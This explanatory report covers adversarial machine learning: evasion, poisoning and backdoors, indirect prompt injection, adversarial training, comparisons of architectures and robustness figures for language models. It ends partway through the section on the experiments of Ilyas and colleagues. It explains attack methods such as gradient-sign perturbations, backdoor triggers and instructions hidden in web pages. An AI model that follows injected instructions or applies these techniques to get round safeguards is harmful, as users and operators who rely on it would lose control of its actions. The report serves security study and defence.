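# How deployment context and training data determine the impact of AI system vulnerabilities

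## When a weakness in a model becomes a vulnerability

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called weights, that training sets using example data. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "stop sign", while a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam". Companies build these models into phone apps, mail servers, cars and passport gates. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make a model misbehave and what its owner can do about it.

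Most models are open to at least some of these attacks. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) makes the stronger claim that every model trained at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner had defended it. If so, an owner who learns that a model has such a weakness still knows very little about how dangerous it is. The same weights can sort photographs on a phone and help steer a vehicle, and an error that wastes a second on the phone can kill someone when the model is steering. The danger depends on the deployment context: who can reach the system and through what interface, what its output controls, and what other safeguards surround it.

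### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by whether they occur during the model's training or after its deployment.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged but alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. In 2004, two groups demonstrated such attacks on the simple linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two other groups independently found an effective method that also works on neural networks. The method uses the gradient, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel moves the model's output. An attacker who can compute the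 gradient changes all the pixels slightly at once, checks the output, and repeats until the label changes. Some attackers need one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), while others accept any wrong label.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or edits training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter in 2008. They supplied training emails that were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. That attack made the filter worse for all its users, whereas a backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to one they had chosen.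 The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. An attacker who uses a backdoor must alter both the training data and the input, and Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack in the literature that requires both.

Whether poisoning is feasible depends on data provenance (the record of where training data came from, who could alter them, and when) and label integrity (how correct the labels are and how safe from tampering). Good labels do not fully prevent poisoning, because in a clean-label attack every altered sample still has a label that looks correct. This suits an attacker who can contribute files but cannot control their labels, such as a malware author who uploads a program to a threat-intelligence service, where antivirus software labels it.

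Vassilev and colleagues put evasion under predictive AI, meaning systems that output a label or a number, and prompt injection under generative AI, which produces text, images or actions. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else, for example in white text on a web page that an assistant has to summarise. Poisoning appears under both. The categories are not perfectly separate, since the pages on evasion include an attack in which a chatbot gives out harmful information because the forbidden word is drawn with typed characters. The distinction is still useful because an adversarial image usually has to stay close to some original. An injected instruction doesn't have that constraint, and its effect depends heavily on what the assistant has permission to do.

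### What the attacker knows and can do

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker with full access, often called "white-box" access, has the model's weights and can load and inspect them on a private computer. An attacker with query access ("black-box") can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a cloud service. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the weights. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which full access as defined here does not include.

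An attacker with query access has a query budget, the number of inputs they can send before someone stops them or they run out of time or money. If the budget is small, they can develop the attack on a surrogate model, which they train themselves or download, and then try it on the target. An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer.

Measurements of a model's robustness are meaningful only relative to a threat model. The two usual measures are robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. A model with 60% robust accuracy against an attacker who is limited to a thousand queries might have close to 0% against one who has the model's weights.

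Spring and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers and security practitioners use "threat model" differently. Researchers declare a threat model and then work within it, much as cryptographers do, while practitioners derive theirs from what attackers can do or have already done. Researchers most often assume that the attacker can change each input only slightly, as measured by a mathematical norm. This assumption makes analysis tractable, but Spring and colleagues doubt that it describes many real attackers, since someone with permission to overwrite a file can usually overwrite all of it. A case in the NIST taxonomy supports their doubt. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using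 gradients.

### The note on gradient descent

On 19 March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notes on software flaws and helps coordinate the response to them, issued vulnerability note VU#425163. The note is about gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, rather than a particular product. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

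The formal statement goes as follows. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label, $f(\theta, x)$ the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ a loss function, which puts a number on how wrong an output is. Training looks for the weights with the smallest expected loss:

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta, x),\, y\big)$$

Finding the true minimum is often computationally out of reach, so engineers settle for good-enough weights $\hat\theta$ that gradient descent turns up. CERT/CC's claim is that an attacker can take an input $x$ to which the finished network gives the label $y$, and find a nearby input $x'$ to which it gives an arbitrarily different label $y'$:

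$$\|x - x'\| < \epsilon, \qquad f(\hat\theta, x) \to y, \qquad f(\hat\theta, x') \to y'$$

The first formula partly explains the second. An expectation is an average over the inputs that turn up in the data. Inputs like $x'$ almost never turn up by chance, so errors on them add almost nothing to the average, and ordinary training does little to remove those errors. An attacker, however, can choose such inputs deliberately. The claim is too strong if $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, because a tiny enough change to an input well inside the region of its label doesn't affect the label. The claim is more reasonable for distances that are small by some practical standard, and experiments have to determine how small.

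CERT/CC was vaguer about how much effort an attack takes. More access generally means less work for the attacker, and in the cases its staff knew of, the work ranged from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. It was even less specific about harm, saying that the impact "varies widely depending on the ML model's purpose" and on the systems the model is part of. The examples are speech recognition that transcribes a sentence the attacker chose, eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla change lanes.

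CERT/CC had no patch to offer, so it recommended adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples to the training data. This makes attacks much harder but does not rule them out. It also recommended ordinary defence in depth, so that the surrounding system protects the model from manipulation. The centre notified no vendors because the note describes no specific product.

### A flaw between a system and its surroundings

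The centre defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Bugs, design decisions and changes in the environment can all cause one. Spring and colleagues base their argument on changes in the environment. They write that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before the aeroplane was invented. Its invention made existing buildings vulnerable without any change to the buildings themselves. Similarly, machine-learning systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars.

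A classifier that mislabels stop signs with stickers on them has the same weakness in a laboratory as in a car, because the tendency to give a wrong label is in its weights. In the laboratory, no security policy depends on the label, so a wrong label violates none. When the label controls a car's brakes, there is a policy, even if nobody has written it down, that the car stops at stop signs whatever a passer-by has stuck on them. The weakness is now a vulnerability because a wrong label can violate that policy.

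Whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the policy, and policies for classifiers are hard to define. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and machine-learning researchers, mention people whose sunglasses make face recognition harder. Wearing them is arguably an attack at a passport gate but plainly not on a sunny street, even though the images could be the same. Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy could be an acceptable rate of false positives or false negatives, which an attacker would violate by repeatedly presenting otherwise rare inputs. But they admit that security analysts find statistical policies difficult to reason about.

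A model's surroundings also include the rest of the system it runs in. Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the trained parameters alone and "AI system" for the model together with its sensors, preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware. An attacker may not need to tamper with the model itself. In one scenario from Spring and colleagues, the attacker alters the benchmark data that the owner uses to check performance. The model then seems to be getting worse for no known reason, and the owner wastes time and money retraining it.

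### Weakness or vulnerability

The centre's analysts could not agree whether VU#425163 described a vulnerability at all. Their dispute was about CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for software flaws. These identifiers matter because the US government's vulnerability database lists only flaws that have one, and when federal rules require agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the database". General kinds of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, go in a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration.

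Spring and colleagues checked the note, VU#425163, against each clause of the 2020 CVE rules. A flaw counts as a vulnerability if a vendor accepts it as one, but gradient descent, which has been used on neural networks since the late 1980s, has no vendor. Without a vendor's acceptance, an issue should count if it violates a product's security policy and may count if it has a negative impact. They thought these two clauses made the best case for the note, since some systems would surely be harmed. Another rule determined how many identifiers to assign. If there is a secure way to use a specification, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier covers them all. Programmers know how to handle the errors in floating-point arithmetic, so products that mishandle them would get separate identifiers. Nobody knew a secure way to train with gradient descent,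 so it would get a single one. The broken hash algorithm MD5 already had a CVE identifier, which set a precedent. They concluded that, by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 deserved an identifier.

Several of the authors and analysts nevertheless thought the flaw belonged among the general weaknesses. They were uneasy that nobody owned the algorithm. They also objected that trained models differ in their exposure to attacker-controlled input, so knowing that a product contains a model trained by gradient descent does not tell you that anyone can exploit it. And many organisations require staff to fix numbered flaws promptly, but the only known fix for this one amounted to defence in depth. Musser and colleagues observe that retraining a model can be expensive and can make it worse on ordinary inputs. Spring and colleagues left the question open. They also tried to score the flaw's severity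 and got the maximum of 10.0, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

The objection about exposure seems the most serious of these, because unequal exposure affects whether a given product has a vulnerability at all. Missing owners and impossible deadlines are administrative problems that a registry could handle by creating a new category.

The rules have since changed, but they still don't settle the matter. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an instance of weaknesses in a product and requires every record to name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, which fits a training algorithm badly. Other clauses favour assigning a number. Assigners may not decide solely on the type of technology, including AI, and should assign a number when in doubt. The rules also still provide for a single number for things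 with no secure use. They accept that changes over time can create new vulnerabilities, as when growth in computing power makes old cryptography insecure, which is much like the aeroplane argument. One clause makes the answer depend on use, because getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique does not ordinarily count as a vulnerability. On a natural reading, an adversarial example that gets past a malware classifier would often receive no number, while a comparable error in a face-unlock feature might. A flaw in Apple's Face ID did receive one, CVE-2019-8760, and Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models.

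NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further than the dissenting analysts did. It argues that models as a class are susceptible to adversarial inputs, so a CVE number on one model gives users nothing to act on. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database runs as designed and the fault lies with the application that passes on raw queries. It allows a possible exception for weights with a deliberately planted backdoor, because people can track such a file as a distinct item. NVIDIA has a stake in this because it releases its own models, but the CVE programme's working group on AI also holds that most issues arise in the applications, according to minutes of the CVE Board. Still, computing as designed does not show that a model has no flaw, since the MD5 hash algorithm also computes as designed and has a CVE number. The better reason to look at the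 application is that it determines exposure and consequences.

### Susceptibility, impact and expected harm

Much of this quarrel becomes easier to follow if one keeps two quantities apart. Susceptibility is how easily an attack of a stated kind succeeds against a model, given stated access. Impact is the harm that a successful attack does in a particular deployment. Vassilev and colleagues gauge risk in a similar way, by the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome. The accounting below is this report's own and splits the threat in two, so that access gets a factor to itself:

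$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{access}) \times \text{loss if the attack succeeds}$$

Here $P(\text{access})$ is the chance that the attacker has the access the attack needs. Suppose two products use the same image classifier, with identical weights. A phone app uses it to sort the user's pictures into albums. A recycling plant uses it to spot lithium batteries on a conveyor belt and remove them before they reach the shredder, where they would start a fire. All the numbers are invented, and the probabilities are per year.

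| Deployment | Chance of access | Chance of success given access | Loss if it succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo app | 0.5 | 0.9 | £1 | £0.45 |
| Recycling plant | 0.02 | 0.3 | £500,000 | £3,000 |
| Plant, with adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.15 | £500,000 | £1,500 |
| Plant, with fire suppression | 0.02 | 0.3 | £20,000 | £120 |

Anyone who can send the phone's owner a picture can attack the app, and the attack nearly always works. To attack the plant, someone has to get a specially patterned battery onto the belt, and the pattern has to work despite dirt and bad light. Although the plant is harder to reach and less susceptible, its expected harm is more than six thousand times that of the app. The fire-suppression system reduces this harm far more than the improved model does, even though it leaves the model just as susceptible.

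The factors affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate each in isolation and multiply. If the manufacturer publishes the weights, more people have full access and each of them also has a better chance of success, so a careful estimate needs a separate line for each level of access. The size of the loss can affect both probabilities. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe expected attacks to be most common where they bring money or strategic advantage, and an extortionist who could threaten the plant with a £500,000 fire would put in more effort than a bored vandal. The 0.02 estimate might be about right for the vandal but far too low for the extortionist. Safeguards can also change two factors at once. For example, an inspector beside the belt could spot some of the patterned batteries and stop the shredder early when one gets through.

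A success rate from a laboratory also can't go straight into the middle column. A benchmark may count every wrong label as a success, while the plant only needs to worry about batteries labelled as something harmless. If a thousand plants buy the same sorting machine, a pattern that works at one will probably work at most of the others. The expected loss per plant stays at £3,000, but fires are more likely to happen at many plants at once.

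## How model architecture and size affect evasion

Two image classifiers can label ordinary photographs equally well while one is much easier to fool. Architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect, and size, usually counted in parameters (the individual weights), both affect this, but generally less than training does. Most of the measurements concern images, where a "small change" is easy to define, and attackers with full access to the model.

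### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with the simplest possible model, a linear one. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w^\top x$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, and may change each input by at most $\epsilon$:

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

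To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker should push every input up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. This means choosing $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the score then rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the picture is, but the change in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

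For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score moves by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.015 (assuming weights of similar size), because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. So a classifier can work well on images from a grainy camera and still fail against an attacker who changes each pixel no more than the grain does.

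A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues approximate it by a linear function near the input. The gradient of the loss $L$ then does the job of the weights, which gives a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier has three inputs, $x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2)$, and weights $w = (2, -1, 3)$. The score is $0.8 - 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.9$, so the logistic function gives the correct label a probability of 71%. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is about $(-0.58, 0.29, -0.87)$, so its signs are $(-, +, -)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the attacker changes the input to $x' = (0.2, 0.7, 0)$. The score falls to $-0.3$ and the probability to 43%, which flips the label. The attacker needed a large $\epsilon$ only because this classifier has three inputs instead of 150,528.

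The attack worked well on the networks of the time. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a maxout network, a neural network built from nearly linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%. They argue that networks are vulnerable because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. They also report that models that are much less linear, such as radial basis function networks, are less vulnerable. If they are right, architecture affects susceptibility, but the resistant architectures are hard to train well.

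The explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that the network is linear in the region around an input. It found that the original image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. These results seem to refute the literal version of the argument, but the attack can work without exact linearity as long as the loss generally keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. The arithmetic about dimension probably explains some of deep networks' vulnerability, though it's hard to say how much.

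### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on inputs as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace each input with the worst one nearby:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker tries to maximize the loss over $S$ (the inner maximum), and the trainer tries to minimize that maximum (the outer minimum). If the loss is small even at the maximum, no attack within $S$ can succeed.

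In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient-sign steps and, after each one, moves the result back inside $S$ if it has left. They then update the weights on the resulting image. To check whether PGD was missing examples with much higher losses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which suggests (but doesn't prove) that other gradient methods wouldn't find much higher ones.

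The number of steps in the attack used for training affects a network's robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples and cut its error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large $\epsilon$, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow range of examples that one step produces and had no robustness against PGD, a multi-step attack. So 17.9% is probably a poor estimate of the earlier network's error rate against a stronger attacker.

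More steps also take more computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 40 on MNIST. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation per image as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as much on MNIST.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but it may have to bend a lot to also avoid a small box around every point. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a tiny convolutional network, which had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to read digits under ordinary training but gave the same answer to every image under PGD training. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial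 examples fell. Extra size gave some protection against one-step attacks even without adversarial training, mostly when $\epsilon$ was small.

On CIFAR-10, a network ten times wider than the standard one could reach 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

That loss of ordinary accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones, matched by architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at the perturbation limits researchers most often use. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 17.5. About half of the baselines have a similar architecture rather than the same one, though all the ImageNet matches are direct.

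Models trained to resist small perturbations can also perform worse in bad weather. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in severe simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. But an outdoor camera is exposed to fog every winter and may never be attacked, so there the defence could easily do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

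### Defences that only hide the gradient

Most attacks with full access to a model follow its gradient, so a designer can disrupt them by making the gradient useless, but this doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The designer can round the inputs, add randomness to the layers, or use units whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. These changes make the gradient zero, noisy or undefined, and PGD gets stuck. An attacker can still succeed by averaging the gradient over many random runs, replacing the layer that disrupts the gradient with a smooth approximation, searching with queries to the model, or preparing the attack on a surrogate model.

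A weak test can make such a defence look excellent. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack at $\epsilon = 0.7$, which lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing pixels by up to 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could really be that accurate, and the attack must have missed adversarial examples.

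RobustBench addresses this with a standard attack called AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based methods with one that needs only queries. An old copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to late 2020, lists four published defences with 89% to 94% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0% to 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, changed the architecture to keep only the most active units in each layer, and scored 18.5% under the attack. Hidden gradients probably account for some of these failures, though some of the original tests may have been weak. The model from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0%, close to the figure they reported.

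Croce and colleagues now generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They reason that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a mathematical guarantee.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

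Until about 2020, nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and so respond first to local patterns such as edges and texture. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all the patches at once. Its arrival raised hopes that the new architecture might be much harder to fool.

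The first results favored transformers over convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on publicly available models and measured a robust accuracy of up to 59.8% for transformers and at most 16.7% for convolutional networks. They argued that transformers rely less on fine-grained patterns, which attackers can easily manipulate. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tested 1,000 ImageNet images and also found transformers more robust.

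The models that Shao and colleagues compared differed in much more than architecture. The standard transformers had between 49 and 304 million parameters and were trained on 14 million images, while most of the convolutional networks were smaller and were trained on ImageNet alone. Shao and colleagues argued that it was fairer to take each model as its designers had tuned it, because a single training recipe might suit one architecture better than another. They also found that training on a larger set of ordinary images did not by itself improve robustness much.

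*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size (about 22 million). Both were trained on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data and reached almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a very small perturbation limit of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy was 22.1% and the convolutional network's was 17.8%. At 4/255, which is about 16 times larger and the usual limit for ImageNet, both scored 0%.

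When both models were trained adversarially, the transformer again had higher robust accuracy, at 35.50% against 26.41% for the convolutional network. The convolutional network's units used the ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero. Replacing only that function with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use, raised the network's robust accuracy to 35.51% and closed the gap.

The result was similar for attacks that paste a few textured patches onto the image. The transformer classified 47.7% of these images correctly, and the convolutional network 19.7%. But the transformer's training had included images that were distorted, blended or cut and pasted together. Training the convolutional network with two of these techniques raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

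It seems fair to compare architectures at the same size, with the same data and training budget, but to train each with a recipe that works for it. When Bai and colleagues trained the transformer with the convolutional network's recipe, its accuracy against PGD dropped by 8.4 points, and when they gave the convolutional network the transformer's optimiser, its training collapsed. Shao and colleagues were therefore right to let the recipes differ, but their comparison did not separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and training.

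Which architecture appears more robust can also depend on the attack. *MIMIR* (2023) cites one group's finding that convolutional networks did better than transformers of the same size against a one-step attack but worse against PGD. *Patch-Fool* (2022) argues that transformers had looked robust because researchers were using attacks designed for convolutional networks, and proposes attacks that exploit self-attention.

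More recent work mostly supports the matched comparison. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, argues that early claims of greater robustness in transformers often rested on unfair comparisons. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a later study that also found no consistent advantage for transformers under ordinary training. By contrast, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks transformers above convolutional networks, but it measures which spatial frequencies a model relies on rather than how often attacks succeed.

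Transformers may well be harder to train adversarially. Bai and colleagues' transformer at first reached only about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack, but reached about 44% once they introduced the image distortions gradually. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that every adversarial training method tested did worse on a standard transformer, and attributes this to noisy gradients. The leaderboard shows that engineers can overcome this difficulty.

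### Is a better architecture a fix?

In the RobustBench tables, the transformer Swin-L ranks first on ImageNet, with 59.68% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 and 78.62% ordinary accuracy. The convolutional network WideResNet-94-16 ranks first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Both models date from 2024 or earlier. The exact order at the top is uncertain because Bunzel lists a different CIFAR-10 model first, at 75.28%, but its score in the RobustBench tables is 73.10%.

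The best way to test the effect of architecture is to compare models of similar size from the same team, since their training is probably similar too. The ImageNet list contains four such pairs from 2023, two from Liu and colleagues and two from Singh, Croce and Hein.

| Team and size | Transformer | Robust accuracy | Convolutional network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, large | Swin-L | 59.56% | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% |
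| Liu and colleagues, medium | Swin-B | 56.16% | ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% |
| Singh and colleagues, medium | ViT-B | 54.66% | ConvNeXt-B | 56.14% |
| Singh and colleagues, small | ViT-S | 48.08% | ConvNeXt-T | 49.46% |

The transformer does better in two of the pairs and the convolutional network in the other two, never by more than 1.5 points. ConvNeXt borrows several design features from transformers, and Singh and colleagues put convolutional layers at the front of their transformers, so the two families are less distinct than they used to be. Still, these comparisons don't suggest that self-attention gives much protection.

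Training makes a far bigger difference. Another team's Swin-B, from 2022, has 38.30% robust accuracy, almost 18 points less than Liu and colleagues' model with the same architecture. The range is even wider on CIFAR-10, where WideResNet-28-10 scores 0% after ordinary training and up to 67.73% after adversarial training. (Some of that range comes from more and better training data.)

Larger models are more robust when the training stays roughly the same. Across the four ConvNeXt models from Singh and colleagues, robust accuracy rises from 49.46% for the smallest to 57.70% for the largest. But size is a poor way to compare models from different sources. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested models on a sample of 1,000 images and found robust accuracy of 49.5% for a transformer with 22.8 million parameters, 49.6% for each of two models with about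 104 million, and 38.8% for the 2022 Swin-B, which has 87.8 million.

So if a vendor says a product is safe from evasion because it uses a newer or larger model, a buyer should ask how the vendor trained the model and against which attacks. Some architectural choices measurably help, such as smooth activation functions and enough capacity for adversarial training. Adversarial examples also tend to transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers, so the choice between them can matter when the attacker doesn't know which one the target uses. But no architecture in these comparisons gave an ordinarily trained model any robust accuracy at the standard limits. Even the best ImageNet model loses about a quarter of its correct answers when an attacker with full access changes each pixel by at most 4/255, and we can infer little from its score about attackers who can make larger changes.

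### Language models: size and reasoning time

Calculations based on tiny changes to pixel values, such as 1/255, don't apply directly to language models because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Attackers swap or add whole tokens instead, sometimes using gradients to choose them.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied families of open models ranging from around ten million parameters to more than ten billion, mostly fine-tuned as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When adversarially trained, they needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to process. Attackers who used more computation succeeded more often, whether or not the model had adversarial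 training. For all the models in the study, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did, although this might eventually reverse for much larger models if the trends continue.

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their operator can scale up this reasoning without changing the model's size or weights. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested how this affects attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model answer an arithmetic problem with 42. In others, the attacker planted instructions in web pages or used adversarial images. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

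The main exception was a set of harmful requests. An arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, but it can be unclear whether a request breaks a content policy. An attacker can look for wording that exploits this ambiguity, and more reasoning did not reliably prevent that. The OpenAI team also describes attacks on the reasoning itself, which get the model to think less or to think unproductively.

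Wu, Xiang and colleagues followed this up with smaller open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). Longer reasoning again made the models more robust when the attacker could not see it, but it made them less robust when the attacker could, because there was more text in which to find or provoke a forbidden output. The same model with the same reasoning budget can therefore be safer in a product that shows only the final answer than in one that also shows the reasoning.

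## How the content of the training set affects evasion

An attacker can move a classifier's score by combining many small changes to its input, but this doesn't explain why the network responds to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the patterns are in the training data and help to predict the labels. Ordinary training favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. If this is right, a network can be easy to fool because it has learned its data well.

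### Patterns that predict well and break easily

A feature, in this account, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

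A non-robust feature, in the sense that matters here, meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats by adding two features together. The first measures the shape of the ears, and the second adds up a faint pattern across thousands of pixels. Both are +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so ordinary training does not favor the ears. The change an attacker is permitted to make can shift the first feature by at most 0.2, but it can shift the second by 3 because every pixel contributes. On a photograph of a dog, the attacker can push the first feature down to 0.8 and the second to −2, so the total is −1.2 and the label becomes "cat".

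### Two experiments on the data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the brittle features from CIFAR-10 to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. Nobody can list such features, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, say a frog, they recorded the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to pick the label. They then took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same numbers as the frog. They labeled the result "frog". Anything left over from the random starting image has no connection with that label, so in principle only the features that the robust network uses can still predict the label.

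They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. Here $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel.

| Training method and data | Unaltered images | Attack, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Attack, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
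| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, filtered by robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, filtered by ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller limit from about 4% to 48%. The control makes it unlikely that the filtering procedure itself was responsible. But the new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, so filtering the data is at best a partial substitute for adversarial training.

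The second experiment kept only the brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target label for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and then relabelled the image with the target. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. In one version they picked the targets at random, so some could match the true label by chance. In the other they used the next class on the list as the target, so all the dogs, for instance, were labelled "frog".

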